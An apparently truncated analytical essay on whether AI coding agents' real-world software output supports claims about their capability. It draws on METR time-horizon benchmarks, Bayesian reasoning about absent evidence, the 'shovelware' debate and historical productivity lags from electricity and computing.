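# What the Software That AI Agents Produce in the Real World Shows About AI Capability

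## Capability claims and how missing output can count against them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a task. Coding agents grew out of autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot, the first widely adopted autocomplete tool of this kind, in June 2022. Later tools did longer pieces of work with less supervision. By 2026, AI companies and many users were reporting that agents could do much of a software developer's job, citing benchmark results and their own experience.

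Critics respond that if agents working on their own can produce programs worth having, there should be examples, and they find few. The claims may be inflated. They may also be true but too recent for the output to have arrived, because new tools take time to change what people produce. Or the software may exist and the usual counts miss it. Choosing between these explanations requires working out what should be visible if the claims are true, and by when. That depends heavily on which claim is meant, because "AI can do a developer's job" can mean at least four things.

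### Four claims

The most modest claim, the task claim, is that an agent can complete a specified task. Someone gives the agent a description of what the code must do, usually with a way to check it, and the agent returns code that passes. A controlled test is enough to settle this claim, so nobody needs to find a finished product.

The much larger product claim is that an agent can start from an open-ended goal, such as "make something small restaurants will pay for", and decide what to build, for whom, and when it is good enough. Testing this claim requires a released product and a record of who made the decisions. A large amount of agent-written code is not enough, because a person may have chosen every feature.

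Another claim is that developers get more done with agents than without them. Testing this requires a comparison, ideally one that randomly assigns people to tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a pilot of this kind in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly given either Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 model or its newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing model). Work with Fable 5 matched Opus 4.6's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't measure how working with AI compares with working without it.

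The last claim, the value claim, is that someone uses the result and is better off for it. Downloads, ratings, revenue and renewed subscriptions are all relevant evidence, but downloads are weaker because people install many apps they never open.

Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the others are false. A developer can write code twice as fast and ship the same amount, and an agent can pass every test on a program nobody wants. But public statements tend to mix the claims. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists near-perfect benchmark scores, which support the task claim, and also promises that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", which is closer to the product claim. Latent.Space ran more than 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) through the same model, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model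 one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right", available for under six dollars an hour.

Other claims are narrower than their headlines. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. This is a claim about tasks, so a shortage of good apps doesn't count against it. Readers also broaden claims themselves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people circulating a chart of performance on software tasks while implying, and sometimes stating outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

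### From a commit to a user

Agents also differ in how closely people watch them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, distinguishes two kinds. "Sync" (interactive) agents write and edit code alongside the developer in real time. "Async" (autonomous) agents take an assignment and work without oversight until they have a result. Claude Code running on a developer's own machine is a typical interactive agent, and OpenAI's Codex running remotely is a typical autonomous one.

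Suppose the users of a recipe app want a button that rescales the quantities for a given number of guests. Someone describes the request on the project's issue tracker, and a developer takes it on. She works on a branch, a separate line of the code, so that her unfinished changes don't affect anyone else's work. Whenever she finishes a coherent piece, such as the arithmetic, the button, or a fix for recipes that now call for one and a half eggs, she saves it as a commit, a reversible change with a short description.

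When the feature works, she opens a pull request, which submits all her changes to her colleagues for review. One of them reads the code, asks her to change how it rounds teaspoons, and merges the result into the project's main branch. Nobody outside the team has the button yet. Some weeks later, the team packages the main branch, including this feature and eleven others, as a release called version 2.4. Users update the app, and a few of them use the button.

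One small feature amounts to three or four commits, one pull request, a twelfth of a release and an unknown amount of use. An interactive agent would have sped up the coding while the developer directed it. With an autonomous agent, she would have assigned the issue and received a pull request, but Demirer and colleagues point out that a person still has to review a pull request before it can be merged. The number of commits could rise several times over while the number of people using the feature stayed the same. Someone who counts commits and someone who counts users may therefore disagree about whether any output is missing.

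### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, which lets anyone compare one model with another. The best-known measure in this dispute is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a human expert needs for it. The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the standard form of such a curve is

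P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Anyone who wants an agent to succeed four times in five has to accept shorter tasks. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% one.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in far less than two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, which is another common misreading. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded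 every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the news site The Information's account of the update, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

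There is less evidence for figures as long as "a work week" than for shorter ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. This makes the Opus 4.6 result uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR later added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November suite has much longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are also estimates.

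The trend in time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to a 40-hour horizon, the true figure could be between about 17 and 92 hours.

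Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Still, even on the low estimate, the best agents complete specified tasks that would take a person a couple of working days.

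The larger problem with arguing from the chart to the product claim is the kind of task METR can use. Its standard tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

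Evidence from real work also suggests that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about agents at work inside the two companies. At 80% success, benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam extrapolated the benchmark side from a general capability index, but a gap this large would remain even after substantial correction.

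In the same post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who works at METR, gives an argument for still extrapolating from tasks to products. Long projects break into pieces more easily than short ones. Five people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long project divides quite naturally, and a project of many person-years always has to be divided. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces, some could act as managers and assign work to the others, and together they might be able to complete projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no sense of the whole might itself be a two-month task.

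How precisely a job is specified makes a large difference to agents' time horizons. In March 2026, Cotra judged that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than a hundred hours on jobs with an extremely precise target, such as writing a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler has a published standard to meet, whereas no such standard exists for a product that small restaurants will pay for.

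### When absence counts as evidence

A failed search for agent-built products is evidence of some strength, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much. In its odds form the rule is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim, and the closer it is to 0, the stronger the evidence.

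Let p be the probability that a true claim would have produced visible output by now, and q the probability that similar-looking output would have appeared even if the claim were false. Since none has appeared, the likelihood ratio is (1 − p) / (1 − q). Two cases with invented numbers show how much this ratio can vary.

If the chance that a search finds output is p = 0.4 when the capability claim is true and q = 0.05 when it is false, the likelihood ratio for an empty search is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Confidence in the claim should then fall modestly, from 50% to 39% or from 80% to 72%. If p is 0.95 and q is unchanged, the same empty search has a ratio of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and confidence should fall from 50% to 5% or from 80% to 17%.

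Changing q has much less effect. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 moves the ratio only from 0.63 to 0.75 in the weak case and barely changes it in the strong case. The dispute is therefore largely about p, and two people who agree on every fact about what agents have shipped can still disagree about what those facts imply.

The value of q matters when a product turns up. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.05, one genuine-looking product multiplies the odds by eight, a much larger change than its absence made. If q is 0.2, because people tend to credit an agent with a product that a developer quietly steered, the same product only doubles the odds. This is why we need a record of who decided what.

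For the product claim, p depends on four steps: somebody gives an agent an open-ended goal and leaves it alone, the agent finishes, somebody releases the result, and an observer notices it and recognises where it came from. If each step has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened, p is 0.41, almost exactly its value in the weak case. For p to reach 0.95, each step would need a probability of nearly 99%. If a company keeps its agent-written tools in-house, the release step fails, however good the tools are.

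The probability p that a true claim has produced something visible rises with time. Suppose a true claim has a 40% chance of producing something visible in any given year, a false one has a 5% chance, and the years are independent. A year without output is then 0.63 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This ratio falls to 0.40 after two such years and 0.10 after five. Lag can reasonably explain missing output at first, but it becomes a weaker explanation with each year that passes without any.

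Capability claims are harder to test against missing output because the agents keep changing. Five years without a product would weigh heavily against a claim about one fixed system. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and evidence about an agent that could manage a day and a half's work in February doesn't settle what one that can manage a week's work could produce. The lack of products in 2025 is good evidence about the agents of 2025. The newest models have been out for only a few months, so for them p has to be the chance that someone would have built, released and drawn attention to a product in that time.

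## The view that missing software refutes the larger claims

Critics who treat missing output as strong evidence argue that if developers had really become several times as productive, the results would be hard to miss. Thane Ruthenis made this case in March 2025, in a question posted on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning. Coding assistants had been around for about two years, and many developers said they now worked five or even ten times faster. Ruthenis asked which projects existed as a result.

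### What would answer the question

Ruthenis hadn't noticed the software he used gaining useful features five times faster or working five times better. He suspected he was out of touch, so he had an AI research tool look for examples. The only one he accepted was an overhaul of old code in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. He was also puzzled that AI companies' chat products offered little beyond a text box and file uploads, since their engineers ought to be the most skilled users of AI.

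He also said in advance that he wouldn't count claims of a tenfold speed-up that didn't name a project. He ruled out economy-wide productivity figures because they could reflect an investment bubble, layoffs because they could be a return to normal hiring after the pandemic, and increases in lines of code because the extra lines might only be padding. He was looking for ordinary software that AI had helped people make faster or better, so he had no interest in another clone of the game Snake or in "wrappers", products that mostly pass the user's requests to a language model. He wanted "concrete, important real-life consequences", or at least a project that had appeared suspiciously fast.

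One reply cited a figure from the start-up investor Y Combinator that language models had written 95% of the code in a quarter of its winter 2025 companies. Ruthenis had excluded this kind of figure. It shows how the companies wrote their code, but not whether they built anything they couldn't have built before.

Ruthenis's tentative explanation was that developers generate code quickly, then spend the time they saved on untangling it. Sometimes the model builds something too large for it to keep track of, and the developer has to start again. Much of what people do finish is a trinket nobody uses or a feature nobody needed. On this account, developers don't notice the lost time because watching a plain-English request turn into half-working code is impressive, while the repairs come later and in small pieces. Ruthenis called this a "conspiracy theory" and didn't fully believe it. He guessed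 that the overall gain was 10% to 30%, so even he thought the tools were useful.

A reader objected that a fivefold gain might be hard to see. It would fit five years of software development into one, but the reader doubted that software had changed much between 2017 and 2022. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's general impression of the apps on their phone, but a weaker answer to the request for named projects. Another reader suggested that firms hadn't yet reorganised around faster programming, and someone replied that start-ups could organise themselves that way from the first day. Nobody in the exchange could name a start-up that had shipped a five-year project in a year.

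### From one developer's stopwatch to public counts

Six months later Mike Judge, a developer with more than 25 years' experience, used data to examine the same question in *Where's the Shovelware?*. Judge (2025) describes himself as an early adopter who had recently told someone that AI made him about 25% faster. He began to doubt that estimate after reading METR's trial, in which experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

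So Judge ran a trial on himself, using a method described in the essay's opening, which usonian (2025) reposted under the same title. Before each task he estimated how long it would take him by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI. He recorded when he started and finished. After six weeks, the tasks he did with AI had taken a median of 21% longer. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting.

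Judge still concluded from the trial that if AI had doubled his speed, he would have seen it. This is reasonable, because a trial can be too small to detect a 20% effect but large enough to exclude a much bigger one. As an invented example, suppose he did 20 tasks with AI and 20 without, and his times typically differed from his estimates by a factor of 2.2 in either direction (one standard deviation on a log scale). The 95% confidence interval around a 21% slowdown would then run from 26% less time to about twice as much. That range includes a useful speedup and a serious slowdown, but not a halving of the time.

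The trial was limited because Judge was the only subject, knew which tasks he was doing with AI, and was already suspicious of it. A coin flip also decided when he used AI, so he might have used it on tasks where he would never have chosen it. Someone who has learned which tasks to give AI could gain a lot from it, even if it would slow them down on average across randomly assigned tasks.

Judge wanted to test claims about the whole industry, and one developer's results couldn't settle much about those. According to dbalatero, in *Veteran Developer Challenges AI Coding Productivity Claims as Exaggerated*, the claims included 78% of developers saying that AI made them more productive and 14% reporting a tenfold improvement. Executives also made large predictions. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying in March 2025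 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In April, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg guessed that AI might do half the development on one project within a year.

Judge's test was to look for shovelware, meaning software produced in bulk with little care for quality. If so many developers were so productive, he wrote, "We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", the main online shop for PC games. As OSnews' *Vibecoding* recounts, he collected figures for new releases on Apple's App Store, Google's Play Store and Steam, and for new GitHub projects and domain registrations. He found every series flat, and argued that nobody could tell from the charts when AI coding tools had become common. Much of the data ended in March or April 2025.

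Judge's search for shovelware was a clever test because he would have accepted even junk. Ruthenis had asked for important projects, so his critics could say that he had set the bar too high.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, had used similar reasoning against the claim that AI makes programmers ten times as productive. He argued that such a large gain should leave evidence, just as an elephant walking through snow should leave tracks, an image he borrowed from the baseball statistician Bill James. Marcus looked for that evidence in studies of programmers. One study of 800 programmers found little improvement and more bugs. Another found a 26% gain for junior developers and only marginal gains for senior ones. Others raised concerns about code quality and security.

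Marcus did find evidence of gains, but thought they were much smaller than claimed. His conclusion is more careful than Judge's, which was that nobody was shipping more than before. A flat chart of app releases can't distinguish a 5% gain from no gain, so it supports Marcus's position better than Judge's. Judge's advice to developers is even harder to defend. He told those who found the tools clunky to trust their gut, though his essay began with evidence that developers misjudge their own speed.

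### How widespread the gains would have to be

The argument rests on three claims that can't all be true: large gains are widespread among developers, gains like these would show up in public releases within months, and public releases are flat. Judge took the first claim from the industry, defended the other two, and concluded that the industry was wrong. Anyone who still believes the gains are large has to reject one of the three claims.

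The word "widespread" matters a great deal here. If a share f of developers become m times as productive and everyone else stays the same, total output is

total = 1 + f(m − 1)

times what it was, assuming that the developers who gained had been producing an average amount before. If 1% of developers become ten times as productive, total output rises by 9%. A rise that small could easily disappear among the ordinary ups and downs of an app store. A few developers could be telling the truth about spectacular gains while every chart in Judge's essay stayed flat.

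If 14% of developers had really become ten times as productive, however, total output would have risen to 2.26 times its earlier level. An anonymous commenter under the heading *Why are there fewer games launched in steam this January than last?* makes the same argument with a lower share. The commenter assumes that at least 5% of developers are using the tools properly, and argues that a tenfold boost for them would be noticeable because Steam gets only about 20,000 games a year. By the formula, it would add 45%, or 9,000 games a year. The commenter thought a true overall gain of around 20% would fit the figures better.

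So flat counts are good evidence against tenfold gains for a large minority of developers, but poor evidence against such gains for a few. They are middling evidence against the claim that most developers gain a little. If everyone became 25% more productive, output would rise by 25%, and the increase should eventually show up in a good data series, but only if people used the extra capacity to release new software.

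Searls (2025), one of Judge's sharpest opponents, agreed with him that large gains weren't widespread. *I've got your shovelware right here* describes a manager whose team had unlimited access to Anthropic's models, yet none of the developers used it during August. Searls also suspects that vendors' statistics overstate use, because a developer who absent-mindedly accepts an autocomplete suggestion and then deletes most of it still raises the "acceptance rate". If only early adopters were using agents seriously, we should have expected flat totals of new software in 2025. But this defence of the technology gives up the claim that managers were acting on, that developers in general had become far more productive.

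Large gains were probably more common by the following winter. For *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 developers about how AI was changing their jobs. Most described changes like those reported by a senior engineer, a former sceptic, who had written to him in January. The engineer guessed that a week's task now took him two days. These are self-reports, whose unreliability prompted Judge's investigation, but they describe much better tools than the ones Judge had tested.

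### How soon the gains would show

Timing is the weakest part of Judge's argument. Searls points out that the data stops around when, in his view, coding tools became worth using. Someone who first used a capable agent in April 2025 and spent two months on an app would have released it after most of the charts ended. Even when Judge published, agents had been useful for only about four months by Searls's reckoning.

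The charts are therefore mostly a test of autocomplete and chat assistants, and quite a strong one. Copilot had been on sale since June 2022, so developers had almost three years to turn faster typing into more releases. After that long, lag is a weak explanation for the missing software. Anyone who claimed in 2023 that autocomplete had made programmers in general ten times as productive was almost certainly wrong.

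In a passage that marco quotes in *Why aren't you using AI to get rich?*, Judge dismisses in advance the objection that the technology is still a work in progress, arguing that "we've had these tools for years now". But for most of those years the tools were autocomplete and chat assistants, not agents. The lack of a surge in apps written with autocomplete over three years is weak evidence about agents that were a few months old.

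The tools then changed again. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates an important turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model. He adds that he wrote his last code by hand around the end of that year, after almost four decades of programming. None of Judge's series could have measured the effect of this change in tools.

Searls had a second, less convincing objection. He argued that a shovelware boom was beside the point, because a single project finished faster than its developer could otherwise have managed would prove that the tools work. His own example took him about three hours at the computer over two days. He estimated that it would have taken weeks by hand, so he wouldn't have bothered. This is decent evidence that an agent can speed up a small, self-contained job for a skilled user. It doesn't show that 14% of developers have become ten times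 as productive, and Judge's argument was about claims of that size.

The argument about counts leaves out that Searls is comparing three hours with weeks of work he would never have done. The project is a gain for him, but calling it a tenfold increase in his productivity would be misleading, because without AI he would have spent the time on something else.

### Whether the counts were flat

Public release counts also depend on app stores' rules, and Google changed the Play Store's rules in the middle of the period Judge studied. Naavik's *Is the era of mobile AI slop games here* explains that from August 2023 Google required new developers to have a business verification number. From November, it required new personal account holders to test an app with at least 20 users before release, a number it later cut to 12. In August 2024, it also swept the store for spam and fake apps. The number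 of new Android games had already halved by the middle of that year. A drop that large could have hidden a real increase in how many games people were making, so the Play Store series deserves little weight.

After the news site LWN printed Judge's line about Tetris clones, Paf (2025), in *We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam*, asked whether anyone would notice more shovelware on Steam when it already had so much. Another reader replied that Steam had been full of it since it stopped vetting games closely, long before the AI boom. This is a fair warning against judging by eye, but it matters less for a count, since a rise from 1,000 bad games a month to 2,000 would be visible in the data even if no customer noticed.

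The counts didn't stay flat for long. In February 2026, Santo returned to Judge's essay, which he had found compelling but not quite convincing when it appeared, in *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026). He reported an analysis by Pete Goldsmith, which found that posts to Show HN, the section of the technology forum Hacker News where people present things they have made, had more than doubled in a year. Hacker News readers are far from typical, but they include many of the early adopters whose output should rise first.

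Game launches on Steam also increased. fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam* finds that by mid-2026, games whose makers disclosed using AI had gone from about 13 launches a month to about 530, and other games from about 1,030 to 1,320, a combined increase of 77%. AI may not have caused all of the growth in the disclosed group, because some of those studios would have made a game anyway, and a disclosure can refer to artwork instead of code. But new apps on the phone stores have also increased sharply since 2025, so it is no longer true that nobody is shipping more than before.

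### From counting software to judging it

Once the software began to appear, critics turned to its value. Cnops (2026), in *Is Show HN Dead?*, looked at the same forum as Goldsmith after his own project quickly vanished from its front page. He describes Show HN as drowning and reports changes in both the number of posts and the engagement each one gets. He suggests that a weekend project carries less "proof of work" than it once did.

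Other sceptics accept more of the case for AI. The muckrAIkers podcast episode *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic* concedes that enormous investment has finally produced something useful in a narrow domain, but denies that this makes the technology general. Agents have rebuilt compilers, web browsers and databases, and the most common challenge from critics in 2026 is to ask where the new kinds of software are.

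Anyone who relied on Judge's argument in September 2025 would be moving the goalposts if they dismissed the increase a year later because most of it is junk. Judge had called shipping more "the only metric that matters", and he had asked for junk. People who relied on his argument should accept that the prediction failed, even if they go on to make a better one. In the passage that marco quotes, Judge, to his credit, says that the tools might improve someday and asks for objective proof that they affect what people ship.

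Ruthenis, by contrast, excluded toys, clones and raw quantities of code from the beginning, so a doubling of weekend projects doesn't answer his question, and he can say so without changing it. Asking whether anyone uses the new software is a fair continuation of what he asked in March 2025.

There is also good reason to care more about value now, because we should expect a flood of poor software whether agents are excellent or only good enough to turn out simple apps cheaply. In the earlier calculation, q is high for shovelware, so its arrival does little to support the larger claims, even though its absence could count against them. Software that many people depend on would be much better evidence, since mediocre agents would rarely produce it.

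Novelty is harder to justify as a general test. Ruthenis himself accepted the COBOL overhaul, which produced nothing new. Most professional programmers spend their careers on software that resembles other software, and nobody concludes that they can't program. One reader of Judge's essay asked why nobody had used an agent to rewrite Redis, a popular database, and published the result. So a successful copy would have impressed at least some sceptics in 2025.

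Novelty does matter for the claim that agents can create products from open-ended goals, because a rebuilt browser or compiler, unlike a new kind of product, has an existing standard to meet. Critics who want to test that ability should say beforehand what would satisfy them. One example is a program with no close predecessor that strangers still use after six months, with a record showing that the agent chose its main features. Otherwise, critics can call any success a copy of something.

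## The view that output lags capability, as it did with electricity and computers

People who believe the larger claims about agents can point to two earlier technologies that seemed to achieve little for years. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s. American offices filled with computers in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity growth slowed. Both technologies eventually raised productivity, so anyone who had taken the early figures as proof that the technology was overhyped would have been wrong. On this view, the software that critics couldn't find in 2025 was delayed, as those productivity gains had been.

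### Solow's paradox

The economist Robert Solow gave the puzzle its best-known form in 1987, when he said you could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity usually means output per hour of work. A broader measure, total factor productivity, compares output with labour and capital combined.

*The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reviewed the research on Solow's remark. The computing power delivered in the US had risen more than a hundredfold since 1970, yet productivity in services seemed to have stagnated. One study found that the average production worker's output rose by 16.9% in the decade or so to 1986, while the average office worker's fell by 6.6%. Another found that computers had added roughly nothing to the output of 60 business units over five years.

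Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations into four groups. Output may have risen without statisticians recording it (mismeasurement). The benefits may take years to arrive, because people and firms have to learn and adjust (lags). Computers may help one firm take business from another and leave the total unchanged (redistribution). Managers may keep buying computers that don't help, because they can't easily tell whether they do (mismanagement). Mismeasurement and lags are compatible with an excellent technology, but redistribution and mismanagement imply that the economy as a whole gains little.

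All four explanations have counterparts in the argument about agents. Ruthenis suspects that developers lose the time they save to untangling generated code, which is close to mismanagement. Many new to-do apps competing for the same users would be redistribution.

In the review, Brynjolfsson estimated how visible the gains should have been. The country's stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's output, so a 20% return on it would have made output 2% higher. But the country had taken about 30 years to build up that stock, so its average contribution to growth would have been less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson calculated that any return between −20% and +40% would have changed annual growth by no more than about 0.1 points, which is too little for national statistics to show whether the investment was very good or very bad.

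Even if computers were as good as their makers said, the benefits were very unlikely to show up in the national figures, so Solow's observation was very weak evidence against them. The studies of individual firms were more worrying, though Brynjolfsson thought their data were poor.

He also predicted that changes in national output would become noticeable "in the near future if computers are productive", because the stock of computers was still growing quickly. He gave no date, but he did say what should happen if he was right about computers.

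### What factories had to change

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of why such a delay might happen. His 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator), used American factories as its example. Electric motors were first used in manufacturing in about 1883, according to Devine in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. They made up 5% of factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

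Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered a whole factory. On each floor, it turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the room. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop all work in the room.

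At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. The switch sometimes saved money, but factories worked much as before. Later, owners divided the machines into groups and gave each group a smaller motor and a shorter shaft.

The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without shutting down the others. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

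Getting the full benefit of electricity often meant building a new factory while the old one still worked. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to this. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which happened on a large scale only after about 1914, as big regional power stations replaced generators inside factories. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

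In 1905, most factory owners used electric motors much like slightly cleaner steam engines, so factory output didn't show what the motors could do once owners found better uses for them. A software team that gives its developers agents but plans, reviews and releases its work exactly as before may be making similarly limited use of a new technology.

David and Wright don't attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to electricity alone, however. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave firms a strong reason to reorganise. British factories also electrified quickly, roughly catching up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, but they didn't see the same surge. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

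The history is also a poor guide to timing. David and Wright estimate that by the late 1980s, computers had spread through the economy about as far as electricity had spread through factories at the start of the century. If computers had followed electricity's timetable, the surge would have begun in the late 2000s. It began in the mid-1990s, and the years after 2007 were slow. David and Wright had warned against this sort of extrapolation. They thought the precedent showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come.

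### The revival after 1995

US productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Solow's paradox appeared to be over, and economists began to argue about whether computers had ended it.

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, used a method called growth accounting, which divides growth into the parts that come from different inputs. In simplified form,

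output growth = (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + remainder

The remainder is growth in total factor productivity, which extra equipment and hours can't explain. Treating computers as a separate kind of capital gives an estimate of what they contributed. Earlier work with the same framework had found only a modest contribution through the early 1990s, so the method didn't automatically favour computers. For the later period, *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* concludes that "information technology largely is the story", with making and using it accounting for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

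Kevin Stiroh, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for a similar effect across industries. If computers caused the productivity revival, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that relied on them most. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, he found that it had. Industries that neither made the technology nor used it heavily had contributed almost nothing to the revival.

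Robert Gordon of Northwestern University accepted that productivity had accelerated but doubted that computers had transformed the economy. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, he attributed the acceleration to faster technical progress in durable manufacturing, which includes computer production, and to heavier investment in computers elsewhere. In the other 88% of the economy, he found no acceleration in the trend of total factor productivity. The Wilson Quarterly's *Is the New Economy History?* quotes his view that the computer's greatest benefits may lie "a decade or more in the past".

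These findings conflict less than they seem to. A firm that buys more computers can produce more per worker, and Oliner and Sichel count this as a contribution from computers. Gordon asked whether firms got more out of their equipment than its cost would explain, and he found no sign that this had begun outside durable manufacturing.

Gordon's result is a problem for the lag view. If firms had spent the 1980s learning to use computers and later benefited from what they learned, output should have grown faster than their spending on equipment could explain. But if computers had become cheap enough for firms to buy many more of them, output per worker would have risen without any delayed learning. The revival is therefore good evidence that a useful technology can take a long time to show up in the statistics, but weaker evidence that the delay came from reorganising work.

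### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that official figures make the waiting period look worse than it is. They are writing about general purpose technologies, such as steam power and computing, which are useful across the economy and keep improving. A firm that adopts one also has to design new processes, retrain its staff and adapt its old software. The results are valuable for years but rarely appear on a balance sheet.

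While the firm is building these things, the statistics include the hours its staff work but not what they produce, so measured productivity falls. Later, the new processes help produce goods that statisticians do count. Since they never counted the processes as an input, the firm seems to get more from the same resources, and measured productivity rises too far. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

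Suppose a company's staff work a fixed number of hours and produce software worth 100 units a year. For two years, a tenth of them stop working on products and build a system for testing and reviewing agents' code, so the company loses 20 units of output in total. Once finished, the system adds 4 units a year, a 20% return on the lost output.

| Year | Output in the statistics | Work on the new system | True total | Measured productivity growth |
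|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | +15.6% |

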